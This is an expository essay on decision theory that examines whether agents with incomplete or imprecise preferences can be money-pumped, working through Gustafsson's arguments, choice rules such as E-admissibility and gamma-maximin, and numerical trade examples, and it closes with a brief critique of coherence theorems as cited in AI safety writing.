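# Money pumps and protection against sure loss for agents with imprecise preferences

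## Agents that compare options by a set of valuations

An agent has imprecise preferences when it leaves some pairs of options unranked. For example, a student may judge law a better career than music on some reasonable ways of weighing money, security and enjoyment, and a worse one on others, without having a view about which weighing is correct. Decision theorists model such an agent with a set of valuations: several utility functions (numerical scores for how good outcomes are), several probability functions (numerical degrees of belief), or several pairs of the two. No valuation in the set takes priority over the others. The agent prefers one option to another when all the valuations rank it higher, and has no preference between them when the valuations conflict.

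Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether an agent that compares options by a set of valuations can be rational. The best-known objection is that it can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one at a time but that leave it with something every one of its valuations ranks below what it started with. Defenders of imprecise preferences respond with choice rules that prevent this loss without requiring the agent to rank all options.

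### Completeness, indifference and gaps

Expected utility theory, the orthodox decision theory, gives the agent a single utility function and ranks uncertain prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) bases the theory on four axioms. The axiom at issue here is Completeness, which requires that for any two prospects X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y (finds X at least as preferable as Y) or weakly prefers Y to X.

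An agent's attitude to any two options X and Y therefore depends on whether it weakly prefers X to Y and whether it weakly prefers Y to X. If only one of these holds, the agent strictly prefers one option to the other. If both hold, it is indifferent. If neither holds, it has a preferential gap. Completeness is the claim that preferential gaps never occur.

These definitions alone barely distinguish gaps from indifference. Both are symmetrical, and in both cases the agent might choose either option. Gustafsson points out that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory, relabelling all its indifferences as gaps would not make its preferences more exploitable. Gaps and indifference differ in practice only when someone slightly changes one of the options.

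The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard illustration in 1986. A person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, even a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. Yet a small rise in the lawyer's salary does not seem to make the legal career better, so the two are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry traces the same reasoning about preferences back to Leonard Savage in 1954 and to Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ruth Chang later named it the small-improvement argument.

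An agent strictly prefers one option to another when all its valuations rank the first higher. If the agent has two valuations, v₁ and v₂, we can write each option as a pair of scores, such as A = (10, 4) and B = (4, 10). A souring of A is a version that every valuation scores slightly lower, here A- = (9, 3), and a sweetening is one that every valuation scores slightly higher, here A+ = (11, 5).

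| Pair | By v₁ | By v₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 11 > 10 | 5 > 4 | strict preference for A+ |
| A and A- | 10 > 9 | 4 > 3 | strict preference for A |
| A+ and A- | 11 > 9 | 5 > 3 | strict preference for A+ |
| A and B | 10 > 4 | 4 < 10 | gap |
| A+ and B | 11 > 4 | 5 < 10 | gap |
| A- and B | 9 > 4 | 3 < 10 | gap |

The gap between A and B is wide. Someone would have to add more than 6 to both of A's scores before the agent strictly preferred it to B, or take more than 6 from both before the agent strictly preferred B. (Some authors require only that no valuation rank the preferred option lower and that at least one rank it higher. The two definitions come apart only when a valuation scores two options equally, which happens nowhere in the table.)

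Strict preference of this kind is transitive because if every valuation puts X above Y and Y above Z, every valuation also puts X above Z. The absence of a preference is not transitive, since the agent has no preference between A and B or between B and A-, but strictly prefers A to A-. The money pump for incomplete preferences relies on this pattern.

The economist Truman Bewley rejects the premise that all choice expresses preference in Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986. An old objection to gaps relies on that premise. It holds that gaps are an illusion, because an agent facing two options must take one of them and its choice reveals what it prefers. In Bewley's version of the objection, someone who chooses x over y either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch, so choice behaviour seems to leave no room for incomparability.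 To see the problem with the premise, let B+ = (5, 11), and suppose the agent keeps A when someone offers B+, and on another day keeps B when someone offers A+. An observer who reads each choice as a strict preference must rank A above B+, B+ above B, B above A+ and A+ above A, which is a cycle, whereas a gap explains the same choices without one.

There is a separate dispute about what explains the gaps. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) distinguishes three common reactions to hard comparisons, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Epistemicists hold that one was more creative or the two were equally creative, though nobody may be able to find out which. Incomparabilists say that none of these relations holds. A third group holds that "more creative" is vague and that the pair is a borderline case. Chang thinks all three have overlooked a fourth positive relation,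 being "on a par", and concludes that a rational agent can take an attitude other than preferring X, preferring Y or being indifferent.

It makes little difference to trading whether an agent regards A and B as incomparable, on a par or borderline. If it compares options as in the table, it faces the same offers in each case. Epistemicism is the exception, because it holds that one ranking is correct and the agent merely does not know which. Given a common scale, the agent could then weight the candidate rankings by their probabilities and get a single valuation.

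### Several admissible utilities

Gaps can come from unsettled values. In the career case, v₁ might give most weight to security and v₂ to artistic satisfaction, while both count extra pay as a good. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory for such agents that parallels the standard one. He thought the completeness axiom was false as a description of people and unpersuasive as an ideal, and called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. In one of his examples, a person prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the chance of coffee is high, and prefers the lottery if the chance is low. The person need not have an exact probability at which the preference switches. There may be a gap between cocoa and the lottery over a whole range of probabilities.

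Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences over lotteries if those preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space (a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets). The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. The set is unique in a well-defined sense, so it depends little on the modeller's choices.

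Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, illustrates a drawback of this representation with apples and oranges. A consumer has no preference between the status quo and gaining four apples for two oranges, and none between the status quo and gaining four oranges for two apples. A fair lottery between the two swaps yields on average one more apple and one more orange, which the consumer prefers to the status quo. So on the expected-value reading, the consumer prefers the lottery to the status quo but doesn't prefer either of its possible outcomes to the status quo.

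The same thing happens with A and B. Let M = (6, 6). M stands in a gap with both A and B, but an even lottery between A and B scores (7, 7) and beats M on both valuations. Lederman proposes to forbid such preferences with an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which an agent may strictly prefer one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This requires giving up the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with a third in equal proportion never changes the preference between them. Lederman shows that a theory without full independence can consistently satisfy Negative Dominance. Most work on incomplete preferences has kept independence and accepted these odd preferences between lotteries.

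### Several admissible probabilities

An agent with settled values can also have gaps if its evidence does not fix a probability. Let A be a bet that pays 12 if a coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and let B pay 2 on heads and 12 on tails. The agent knows that someone has bent the coin and takes two probabilities of heads seriously, 80 per cent and 20 per cent. At 80 per cent, A is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 and B is worth 4; at 20 per cent, the values are swapped. These are the same scores as in the table. A- is A with a fee of 1, A+ is A with a bonus of 1, and M is a certain payment of 6. On this reading, Lederman's complaint does not apply to the even lottery, because both bets can pay 12, which is better than 6.

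The idea that some probabilities cannot be compared numerically goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes in 1921, and the statistician I. J. Good later held that most subjective probabilities can only be placed within an interval. From the 1970s on, the philosopher Isaac Levi made sets of probabilities central to a theory of rational belief. He wrote that an agent may refuse to settle on a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence would make any number arbitrary, rather than because of a failure of introspection (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probabilities). Peter Walley developed the approach into a full theory of statistics in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which gave the field its name.

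Both thought that a precise probability can assert more than the evidence supports. An orthodox agent may assign heads a probability of one half both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin of wholly unknown bias. That number alone does not show how much better the evidence about the tested coin is. With a set of probabilities, the agent can assign exactly 0.5 to the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) entry, which describes the set as a "credal committee" with one member for each probability function, also gives the orthodox reply that a well-evidenced 0.5 moves less when new tosses come in, so an orthodox agent can encode the weight of its evidence in its conditional probabilities. This reply accounts for learning, but it gives the agent no reason to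 prefer betting on the tested coin, a preference many people have.

Bewley came to the subject from economics, by way of Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. People disagree all the time about joint decisions and hardly ever offer to bet on who is right, whereas orthodox agents with different probabilities should be eager to. Bewley kept the usual axioms apart from completeness and proved that they yield a closed, convex set Π of probability functions such that

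x is strictly preferred to y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π,

where E_π[x] is the expected value of x according to π. Combined with a reluctance to leave the status quo, this explains the missing bets. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 60 and 80 per cent may bet with someone who puts it between 20 and 50, but not with someone whose range is 40 to 70, because the ranges overlap.

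Instead of requiring unanimity, an agent could weakly prefer x to y whenever at least one of its probabilities favours x. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, treat these as opposite ways to use several probabilities. The "for all" rule keeps transitivity but gives up completeness, and the "for some" rule does the reverse. In the example, the "for some" rule violates transitivity because A is weakly preferred to B (by v₁) and B to A+ (by v₂), but A is not weakly preferred to A+ under any valuation. Unanimity avoids this violation but leaves many pairs unranked.

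### Choosing from one menu

An agent must still choose between two options when its preferences don't rank them, so incomplete preferences need a separate rule that turns them into choices. The literature offers several such rules, and they disagree even on menus with very few options.

Under the permissive rule, the agent may choose any option unless it strictly prefers another available option. From A and B it may take either. From A, A- and B it may take A or B, but not A-, because A is there. Remove A from the menu, and A- becomes acceptable again, since B does not beat it. (Gustafsson would say that neither choice across a gap is irrational, and stop short of calling both permitted; he adds that nothing in his money-pump arguments turns on the difference.)

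Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, requires an option to be best in the menu under at least one valuation. It agrees with the permissive rule on the menus just mentioned, but not when M joins A and B. The permissive rule allows M because no option beats it on both valuations, while E-admissibility excludes it because v₁ ranks A first and v₂ ranks B first. Levi also required the set of valuations to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. M is still excluded, because either A or B scores at least 7 on any average of v₁ and v₂. An option worth (8, 8) would be allowed, since the even average ranks it above both A and B.

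Under the status-quo rule, which is Bewley's inertia assumption, the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. It will trade A for A+ but not for B, and it will not trade B for A, A+ or A-. Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it, without which choices between options the agent cannot rank would be arbitrary. The assumption also requires a status quo, and much of Bewley's paper discusses what that could mean for someone who plans a whole life in advance.

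An agent using gamma-maximin, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected values are 4 for A and B, 3 for A-, 5 for A+ and 6 for M.

| Menu (option now held comes first) | Permissive rule | E-admissibility | Status-quo rule | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B | keep A | A or B |
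| B, A- | B or A- | B or A- | keep B | B |
| B, A+ | B or A+ | B or A+ | keep B | A+ |
| A-, A, B | A or B | A or B | trade for A | A or B |
| A, B, M | A, B or M | A or B | keep A | M |

An agent that follows gamma-maximin has complete preferences, even though it holds a set of probabilities. A and B tie, and the smallest sweetening or souring of either breaks the tie, as expected when an agent is indifferent. The rule also needs scores on a common scale. The coin bets meet this requirement because they involve several probabilities but only one utility function. Several utility functions do not share a scale, because the unit of each is arbitrary. Doubling v₂ in the career example changes the options to A = (10, 8) and B = (4, 20), so A now wins by 8 to 4 instead of tying with B at 4, although the agent's values have not changed. The other three rules compare options within one valuation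 at a time, so their verdicts stay the same.

### Choosing more than once

All these rules apply to a single menu. Problems arise when the agent faces a series of menus and its choice now affects which options it has later. A decision tree represents such a series. Each node is a choice, and each branch leads to another choice or to a final outcome. A plan specifies what to do at every node the agent might reach.

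An agent in a decision tree can suffer two kinds of harm by its own standards. It takes a sure loss if it ends with something strictly worse, by every valuation or in every state of the world, than what it could have kept. For example, starting with A and finishing with A- is a sure loss of 1 on both scores. The agent misses a sure gain if it ends with something strictly worse than an available series of choices would have secured, such as finishing with A when it could have made choices certain to lead to A+.

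How easily an agent falls into either depends on how far ahead it looks. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were its only one. An agent that uses backward induction starts at the end of the decision tree, predicts what it would choose there, and takes those predictions as given when making earlier choices.

Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can taste two extra lumps of sugar but not one. For the sake of health, the drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three, but prefers three to one for the taste. The drinker starts with a one-lump cup. A trader offers to exchange it for a three-lump cup, then that for a two-lump cup, and then that for a one-lump cup at a small fee. A drinker who considers each offer without looking ahead accepts all three and ends up with one lump again, having paid the fee.

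Using backward induction, the drinker sees that they would accept the last offer, so accepting the middle one would mean ending with one lump and paying a fee. The drinker prefers three lumps to that, and so accepts the first trade, refuses the next, and pays nothing. Gustafsson also builds other trees in which agents with circular preferences like these are exploited despite their foresight. He holds that any such argument counts only if the agent knows the whole tree in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

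To use backward induction, an agent must first predict what it will choose at the final node. The drinker's strict preferences make this possible. But if the final choice is between A- and B, an agent with the valuations v₁ and v₂ has a gap between the two options, so it may take either and cannot tell in advance which.

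## The money pump for incomplete preferences

A trader can turn that uncertainty into a loss. Suppose the agent holds A and follows the permissive rule. The trader offers B for A, and the agent may accept because it has a gap between the two. The trader then offers A- for B, and the agent may accept again because there is a gap here too. It now holds A-, which both of its valuations rank below A. Chang (1997) suggested a sequence of this kind in her *Introduction* to a volume on incommensurable values. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump because the trader has to sour only one option.

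In the career example, a lawyer leaves the law to become a clarinetist, and later returns to the old law job at a slightly lower salary. Someone who cannot rank the two careers need not see either move as a mistake, but together the moves leave the lawyer in the same job with less pay.

### Checking the trades against both valuations

The first two trades in the table make up the pump. The last two repeat it with options the trader has made worse once more.

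| Trade | Agent now holds | Change by v₁ | Change by v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | A = (10, 4) | | |
| A for B | B = (4, 10) | −6 | +6 |
| B for A- | A- = (9, 3) | +5 | −7 |
| A- for B- | B- = (3, 9) | −6 | +6 |
| B- for A-- | A-- = (8, 2) | +5 | −7 |

An agent with only the valuation v₁ would keep A, and one with only v₂ would trade A for B and stop there. Neither would end up with A-. An agent with both valuations can, because the permissive rule lets it act on v₂ in the first trade and on v₁ in the second.

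It would refuse to swap A for A- directly. The trader succeeds only by offering A- after A has gone.

The loss can also grow. Each lap of two trades takes one unit off both scores, so after n laps the agent holds an option worth

(10 − n, 4 − n).

Every step crosses a gap, however large n becomes, because the trader worsens both options at the same rate. After seven laps the agent holds an option worth (3, −3). Both valuations now rank even the original B above it, yet the agent may still swap it for an option worth (−3, 3) and begin an eighth lap. The laps can continue until the agent has nothing left to lose.

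The width of the gap limits what the trader can charge for one lap. If the fee is s, the second trade takes the agent from (4, 10) to (10 − s, 4 − s). If s exceeds 6, both valuations favour keeping B, so the agent refuses. The agent may accept any fee below 6.

This argument assumes an agent without memory, which compares only what it holds with what the trader offers. It shows only that the agent may lose this much, since a permissive agent may refuse any of these trades.

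### The older pump for cyclic preferences

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*, published the first money-pump example, which they credited to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a university dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full to the associate post and the associate to the assistant post, for the prestige, but prefers the assistant to the full post because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays $20 to move to the assistant post, $20 to move to the associate post and $20 to move back to the full professorship, and is left with the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson is not sure that the 1955 example was meant to show anyone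 paying for something they could have kept for free. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may only have wanted to show that such a person would regret any choice among the three.

The candidate strictly prefers what each trade leads to, so refusing a trade would mean acting against a preference. In the Single-Souring pump, the agent can refuse either trade without doing so. The cyclic pump also can't be used against an agent with a set of valuations, because the preferences shared by all the valuations never form a cycle.

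The two pumps differ again when the agent looks ahead. Foresight stops the simple cyclic pump, as it did for the coffee drinker. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz recalls that he believed foresight always protects cyclic agents until 1997, when he found a pump that works on them if the trader repeats offers they have refused. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) replaces it with a shorter one. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The trader will offer A-, then B, then C, leaving as soon as the agent accepts one.

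The agent reasons backwards, and its strict preferences determine its choice at every step. At the last offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer it is choosing between A- and B. If A- is only slightly worse than A, the agent prefers A- to B, so it accepts the first offer and pays for A, which it could have kept by refusing all three offers.

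An agent with preferential gaps has no such chain of strict preferences, so backward induction does not determine what it would choose at the last node of the Single-Souring pump.

### A gain that the agent misses

The status-quo rule protects an agent with a set of valuations from the Single-Souring pump. Every trade the agent makes is a strict improvement, so after any number of trades it holds either what it started with or something better by every valuation. The agent refuses to trade A for B, so the trader never gets to offer A-.

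In the single-sweetening case, the trader instead offers B for A and then A+ for B. The two trades change the agent's position by −6 and +7 on v₁, and by +6 and −5 on v₂, so accepting both gains one unit on each valuation. A status-quo agent doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it refuses the first trade, keeps A and misses a sure gain.

Looking ahead does not help the agent. It can see that A+ will be offered second, but also that it will refuse A+ once it holds B, because of the gap between them. It therefore treats accepting the first offer as ending with B. If the trader would keep sweetening the options, through B+, A++ and so on, the agent forgoes one more unit on both valuations with each lap.

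A permissive agent may accept both trades and collect the gain. It may also refuse the first trade and miss the gain, or stop at B, which is not strictly worse than A+.

Philosophers usually treat the missed gain as less serious than the loss. On Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument has to show that the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, and the status-quo agent pays nothing. But A is worse than A+ by exactly as much as A- is worse than A. The cases differ only in what the agent held at the start, and an agent that cares about where it ends up has little reason to treat that difference as decisive.

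### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if the agent can rationally go along at every step but could also rationally refuse at some step. Gustafsson and Espinoza drew this distinction in 2010. The shorter pump for cyclic preferences is forcing, but the Single-Souring pump is non-forcing because both its trades are between options separated by a preferential gap.

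A non-forcing pump is an unreliable way to make money. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap. Half the time it keeps A. A quarter of the time it takes B and stops there, so the trader has given up B for A, perhaps without wanting to. The agent ends with A- in the remaining quarter of cases. A trader can improve these odds by repeating refused offers, but can't force the agent to accept any particular one.

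The distinction also affects whether the agent's preferences are to blame for the loss. A cyclic agent in a forcing pump loses money by doing what its preferences require. An agent with gaps ends up with A- after two choices that its preferences didn't settle, and which it made some other way, perhaps by a coin toss or a habit of saying yes. One could fix the problem by changing how the agent chooses across gaps, without changing its preferences. An argument that the preferences themselves are irrational has to rule out this fix.

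### The case against accepting B

Gustafsson's argument has two stages. He first claims that an agent with a gap between A and B acts irrationally if it trades A for B while knowing that an offer of A- comes next. He then builds a longer series of offers in which an agent with this sort of caution pays for something it could have kept for free.

The argument requires that a gap between two options can persist when the trader makes one of them slightly worse. Gustafsson stipulates that this is true of at least one option in any gap. If making either option worse by any amount would produce a preference, he treats the agent as indifferent. He then assumes that this insensitivity is symmetrical, so if a gap persists when one option is made slightly worse, it also persists when the other is. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions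 under which such small changes reveal that preferences are incomplete. They add that these arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

For an agent with a set of valuations, both assumptions follow when the valuations conflict. If one valuation ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, souring either option by less than both margins leaves the conflict in place. Ties can be an exception. Let C = (10, 4) and D = (10, 10), and suppose the agent strictly prefers an option only if every valuation ranks it higher. The agent then has no strict preference between C and D, because v₁ ranks them equally. Slightly souring D still leaves it without a strict preference, but slightly souring C makes D better on both valuations, so symmetry fails. On the looser definition, which allows a tie on one valuation, the agent strictly prefers D from the start and the exception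 disappears.

Other objections are that the trader can't always find a suitable souring. A person may have a gap between existing and never having existed, and there may be no slightly worse version of never having existed. Gustafsson replies by limiting the argument to outcomes that could occur in some decision the agent might face. A gap might also be so narrow that losing even the smallest coin is too large a souring, in which case the trader can offer a small chance of losing the coin instead. The agent then pays only some of the time, and the trader still risks nothing.

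Gustafsson's central premise, the Principle of Unexploitability, is that an agent must not follow a plan that ends with a souring of X if it knows the whole series of offers and could keep X by refusing them all. He also relies on a wider principle about two successive choices. If the agent can either take X or move on to a choice between X- and some Y, then moving on and taking X- is an irrational sequence of choices, even if the agent did not start with X.

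Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable proves anything about an agent's rationality. Although he found the pump that works on cyclic agents with foresight, he concludes that if cyclic preferences are irrational, this has to be shown some other way. He suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, which applies to each choice and not to the whole series. On this view, an agent that ends with A- may have made two reasonable choices and had bad luck. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the agent knew about both offers in advance and could easily have kept A. It is easier to accept for a gap than for a cycle, since the agent with a gap wasn't bound to lose.

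### Which of the two choices is at fault?

Gustafsson thinks that if the sequence is irrational, at least one of the two choices in it must be irrational too. Under his Principle of Rational Decomposition, if an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes a series of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, at least one of those choices is irrational. Adam Elga, whose pair of bets raises a similar problem for imprecise probabilities, defends a principle much like it.

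Rabinowicz has proposed a counter-example in which an agent is undecided between two rankings. One puts B above A and A above A-, as v₂ does, and the other puts A above A- and A- above B, as v₁ does. Trading A for B is not irrational, since the first ranking favours it, and neither is trading B for A-, since the second favours that. But making both trades is irrational, because the agent ends up with A- instead of A, and both rankings put A above A-.

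Gustafsson objects that this agent is myopic, and that an agent that looked ahead would consider the second trade when deciding on the first. Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that the agent is wrongly confident that it would stop at B. Gustafsson answers that even then, a ban on the sequence cannot guide anyone, because people choose at particular moments. If an agent does nothing irrational at any moment, the ban never gives it a reason to act differently.

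That answer depends on the claim that the ban gives no guidance. An agent that remembers having held A could use the ban as a reason to refuse A- at the second trade. Gustafsson recognizes this and points out that accepting A- would then be irrational, as Rational Decomposition requires. So someone who believes the agent should use its memory to avoid the loss can accept the principle. They disagree with Gustafsson about whether accepting A- can be irrational.

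He denies that it can. By then the agent can no longer get A and is choosing between A- and B, with a preferential gap between them. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach. Refusing A- because A was once available would be honouring a sunk cost.

One way to resist the argument is to appeal to forward induction, which means deliberating on the assumption that one's earlier choices were rational. If trading A for B was rational, the agent cannot have been going to trade B for A-, so it must now keep B. Gustafsson rejects this appeal. In game theory, players use forward induction to predict other players' next moves from their earlier ones, but at the second trade there is nothing left to predict. He also sees no reason why the agent should care about making its first choice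 look rational.

The sunk-cost charge seems weaker here than in the usual cases. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive gives up an evening they would have preferred. An agent that refuses A- because it once held A gives up nothing that it prefers to B. Its preferences don't settle the choice, so it uses its history to decide. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about the cyclic pump, objects more generally that Gustafsson seems to assume an agent with no memory. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, the objection is fair insofar as Decision-Tree Separability prevents a remembered option from making any present choice irrational. An agent with memory could, for example, refuse any option strictly worse than one it has already turned down.

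Since Gustafsson considers the second choice permissible, he has to hold that the first is irrational. He adds that the first choice is the one the agent would regret, because that is when it turned down something better than it ended up with. But an agent that trades A for B and then keeps B has lost nothing. In a footnote to *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson held that the first trade is irrational if the agent goes on to take A- and permissible if it keeps B. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on later events. That violates a principle he calls Future-Choice Independence, under which predictions about later choices may affect what it is rational to do now, but the later choices themselves may not.

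Together these principles give the conclusion of the first stage:

1. Suppose the agent trades A for B, and consider the case in which it then takes A-.
2. That sequence is irrational, because the agent could have had A.
3. So one of the two choices is irrational, by Rational Decomposition.
4. It is not the second, by Decision-Tree Separability.
5. So it is the first, and by Future-Choice Independence the first trade is irrational whatever the agent does next.

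Gustafsson calls the general rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. In short, an agent that can take X now must not move on to a choice between X- and Y unless it strictly prefers Y to X-. He also defends the rule more loosely for the present case, on the grounds that trading A for B can lead to something worse than A but not to anything the agent prefers to A.

### The forcing version

An agent that obeys this rule keeps A and loses nothing to the Single-Souring pump. Gustafsson therefore needs a different series of offers to show that gaps are irrational. A set-up due to Peter Hammond nearly does this. The agent first chooses whether to face a later choice between A- and B or one between A and B-. Both branches carry the risk of ending with a soured version of something the agent could have had, so caution cannot help. But the agent may also end with B after starting with A, which is no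 clear loss to the agent and no clear profit to the trader.

His own solution is the Precaution Money Pump. The agent holds A and knows that it will get up to four offers. If it accepts one, the trader leaves. If it refuses all four, it keeps A.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | What precaution implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A- = (9, 3) | offer 2 | must accept |
| 2 | A-- = (8, 2) | offer 3 | may accept or refuse |
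| 3 | B = (4, 10) | offer 4 | must accept |
| 4 | B- = (3, 9) | keeps A = (10, 4) | may accept or refuse |

The reasoning starts at the bottom of the table, with offer 4. There the agent has a gap between B- and A, so it might take either. At offer 3 it can have B. If it refuses, it might end with B-, which is worse than B, or with A, which it does not prefer to B, so Precaution requires it to take B. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between A-- and B. It has a gap between these too, so it might take either. At offer 1 it can have A-. If it refuses, it might end with A--, which is worse than A-, or with B, which it does not prefer to A-, so Precaution requires it to take A-. Unlike in the Single-Souring pump, then, the agent must pay one unit for the option it held at the start.

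A standard worry about this kind of reasoning is that, if refusing offer 1 is irrational, an agent that has reached offer 4 has already acted irrationally and may have no reason to expect itself to be rational from then on. Gustafsson answers with a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the agent trusts its own rationality only at points it can reach without an irrational choice.

Suppose it can reach all four offers that way. Then it trusts itself throughout, and precaution requires it to accept offer 3, so it cannot rationally reach offer 4. Suppose instead that it can rationally reach offer 3 but not offer 4. It would then take B at offer 3 and might take A-- at offer 2, so precaution requires it to accept offer 1, and it cannot rationally reach offer 2. The only remaining case is that it can rationally reach offer 2 but not offer 3. It would then have to accept A-- at offer 2. But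 it strictly prefers A- to A--, so it should have accepted offer 1. All three cases lead to a contradiction, so refusing offer 1 is irrational.

In another version, Gustafsson adds rounds of offers at the start, and the agent pays a large sum at once to avoid a long series of such pumps. This requires the preferential gaps to persist when small amounts of money change hands.

Gustafsson then generalizes from this situation using his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, on which preferences are irrational in every situation if having them would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. Whether an agent is rational should not depend on whom it meets. Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think it very unlikely that it will ever face such a situation. Gustafsson considers the likelihood irrelevant because he is assessing the preferences,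 not predicting the losses they will cause.

Completeness may also seem impossible to satisfy, because no finite mind could form an opinion on every pair of options. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add any two numbers because it stores a procedure for addition, not every sum. This answers the worry about storage, but not the problem raised by Raz's lawyer and clarinettist example, in which the person compares the options and still does not arrive at a ranking.

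### Does precaution forbid harmless choices?

The forcing version depends on the precaution rule, which has some odd results. Suppose an agent would like to trade A for B and keep B. If that is the only offer, the agent may accept it. If the agent learns that the trader will then offer A- for B, the rule forbids the first trade, even though the agent could refuse the second. A trader could therefore keep the agent from moving to B by announcing that a worse offer will follow.

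In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent with only v₁ would refuse all four offers and keep A, worth 10 to it. An agent with only v₂ would refuse the first two and take B, also worth 10 to it. Neither would accept A-, yet an agent that has both valuations and follows them where they agree must accept it. This agent pays because it may not rely on itself to make a later choice that its preferences allow, whereas the agent in the cyclic pump pays because of its strict preferences.

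The rule also ignores how likely the bad outcome is. Suppose that at offer 3 the agent thinks there is a probability p that it would take B- at offer 4 and a probability 1 − p that it would keep A. Refusing B then has expected scores of

(10 − 7p, 4 + 5p),

compared with (4, 10) for B. Unless p is at least 6/7, or about 86 per cent, v₁ favours refusing, while v₂ always favours accepting. So for most values of p the agent has a gap between B and refusing B. Precaution requires it to accept B even if p is one in a million. The same happens at offer 1. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to end with A-- or B after refusing, refusing is worth (6, 6) and A- is worth (9, 3), which is another gap.

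The rule would make sense if the agent were indifferent between A and B, because any gamble between A and the slightly worse B- would then be worse than getting B for certain. When there is a gap between A and B, a chance of B- need not make the gamble worse than B. The claim that refusing B has no possible benefit holds only if something must be better on every valuation to count as a benefit. On v₁, keeping A is worth 6 more than taking B. The rule disregards this gain because it is not a gain on v₂, but lets a possible loss of one unit decide the choice because it is a loss on both valuations.

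Gustafsson replies to objections about probability by pointing out that his derivation doesn't refer to the agent's beliefs. He considers an agent that is certain it would break the later tie in favour of B. Many people would say that this agent may safely trade A for B. He thinks they tacitly assume that it would be irrational for the agent to depart from its tie-breaking rule later, an assumption that Decision-Tree Separability excludes. The reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on Separability. Because of Separability, an agent that is certain to keep A at offer 4 must still accept B at offer 3.

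The argument has another weak point at offer 3. If the agent, which started with A, refuses B and then takes B-, it has swapped A for an option with a preferential gap between it and A. The agent has not paid for something it could have kept by walking away, so it violates only the wider principle about two successive choices, not the Principle of Unexploitability. Elsewhere in the book, discussing a different pump for cyclic agents, Gustafsson remarks that an agent that begins with A and ends with a soured B has not paid for what it could have kept for free. Someone who accepts only the narrower principle can condemn the route from A to A- and still let the agent refuse B at offer 3, which is enough to stop the argument.

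Precaution sometimes favours trading. Gustafsson also defends a more general version of it, which compares every outcome that each option might rationally lead to. In the single-sweetening case, trading A for B leads to B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so the general version requires the trade. The status-quo agent therefore violates it by keeping A in that case, although it requires the same agent to keep A in the Single-Souring pump.

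### Money-pump arguments are not theorems

The "coherence theorems" usually cited in writing about AI safety don't prove the claim they are cited for, which is that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than others it could have followed. The best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, proves that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It isn't about trades or losses. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain the agent's degrees of belief and leave open whether its preferences are complete. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that the agent could improve on without giving anything up, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

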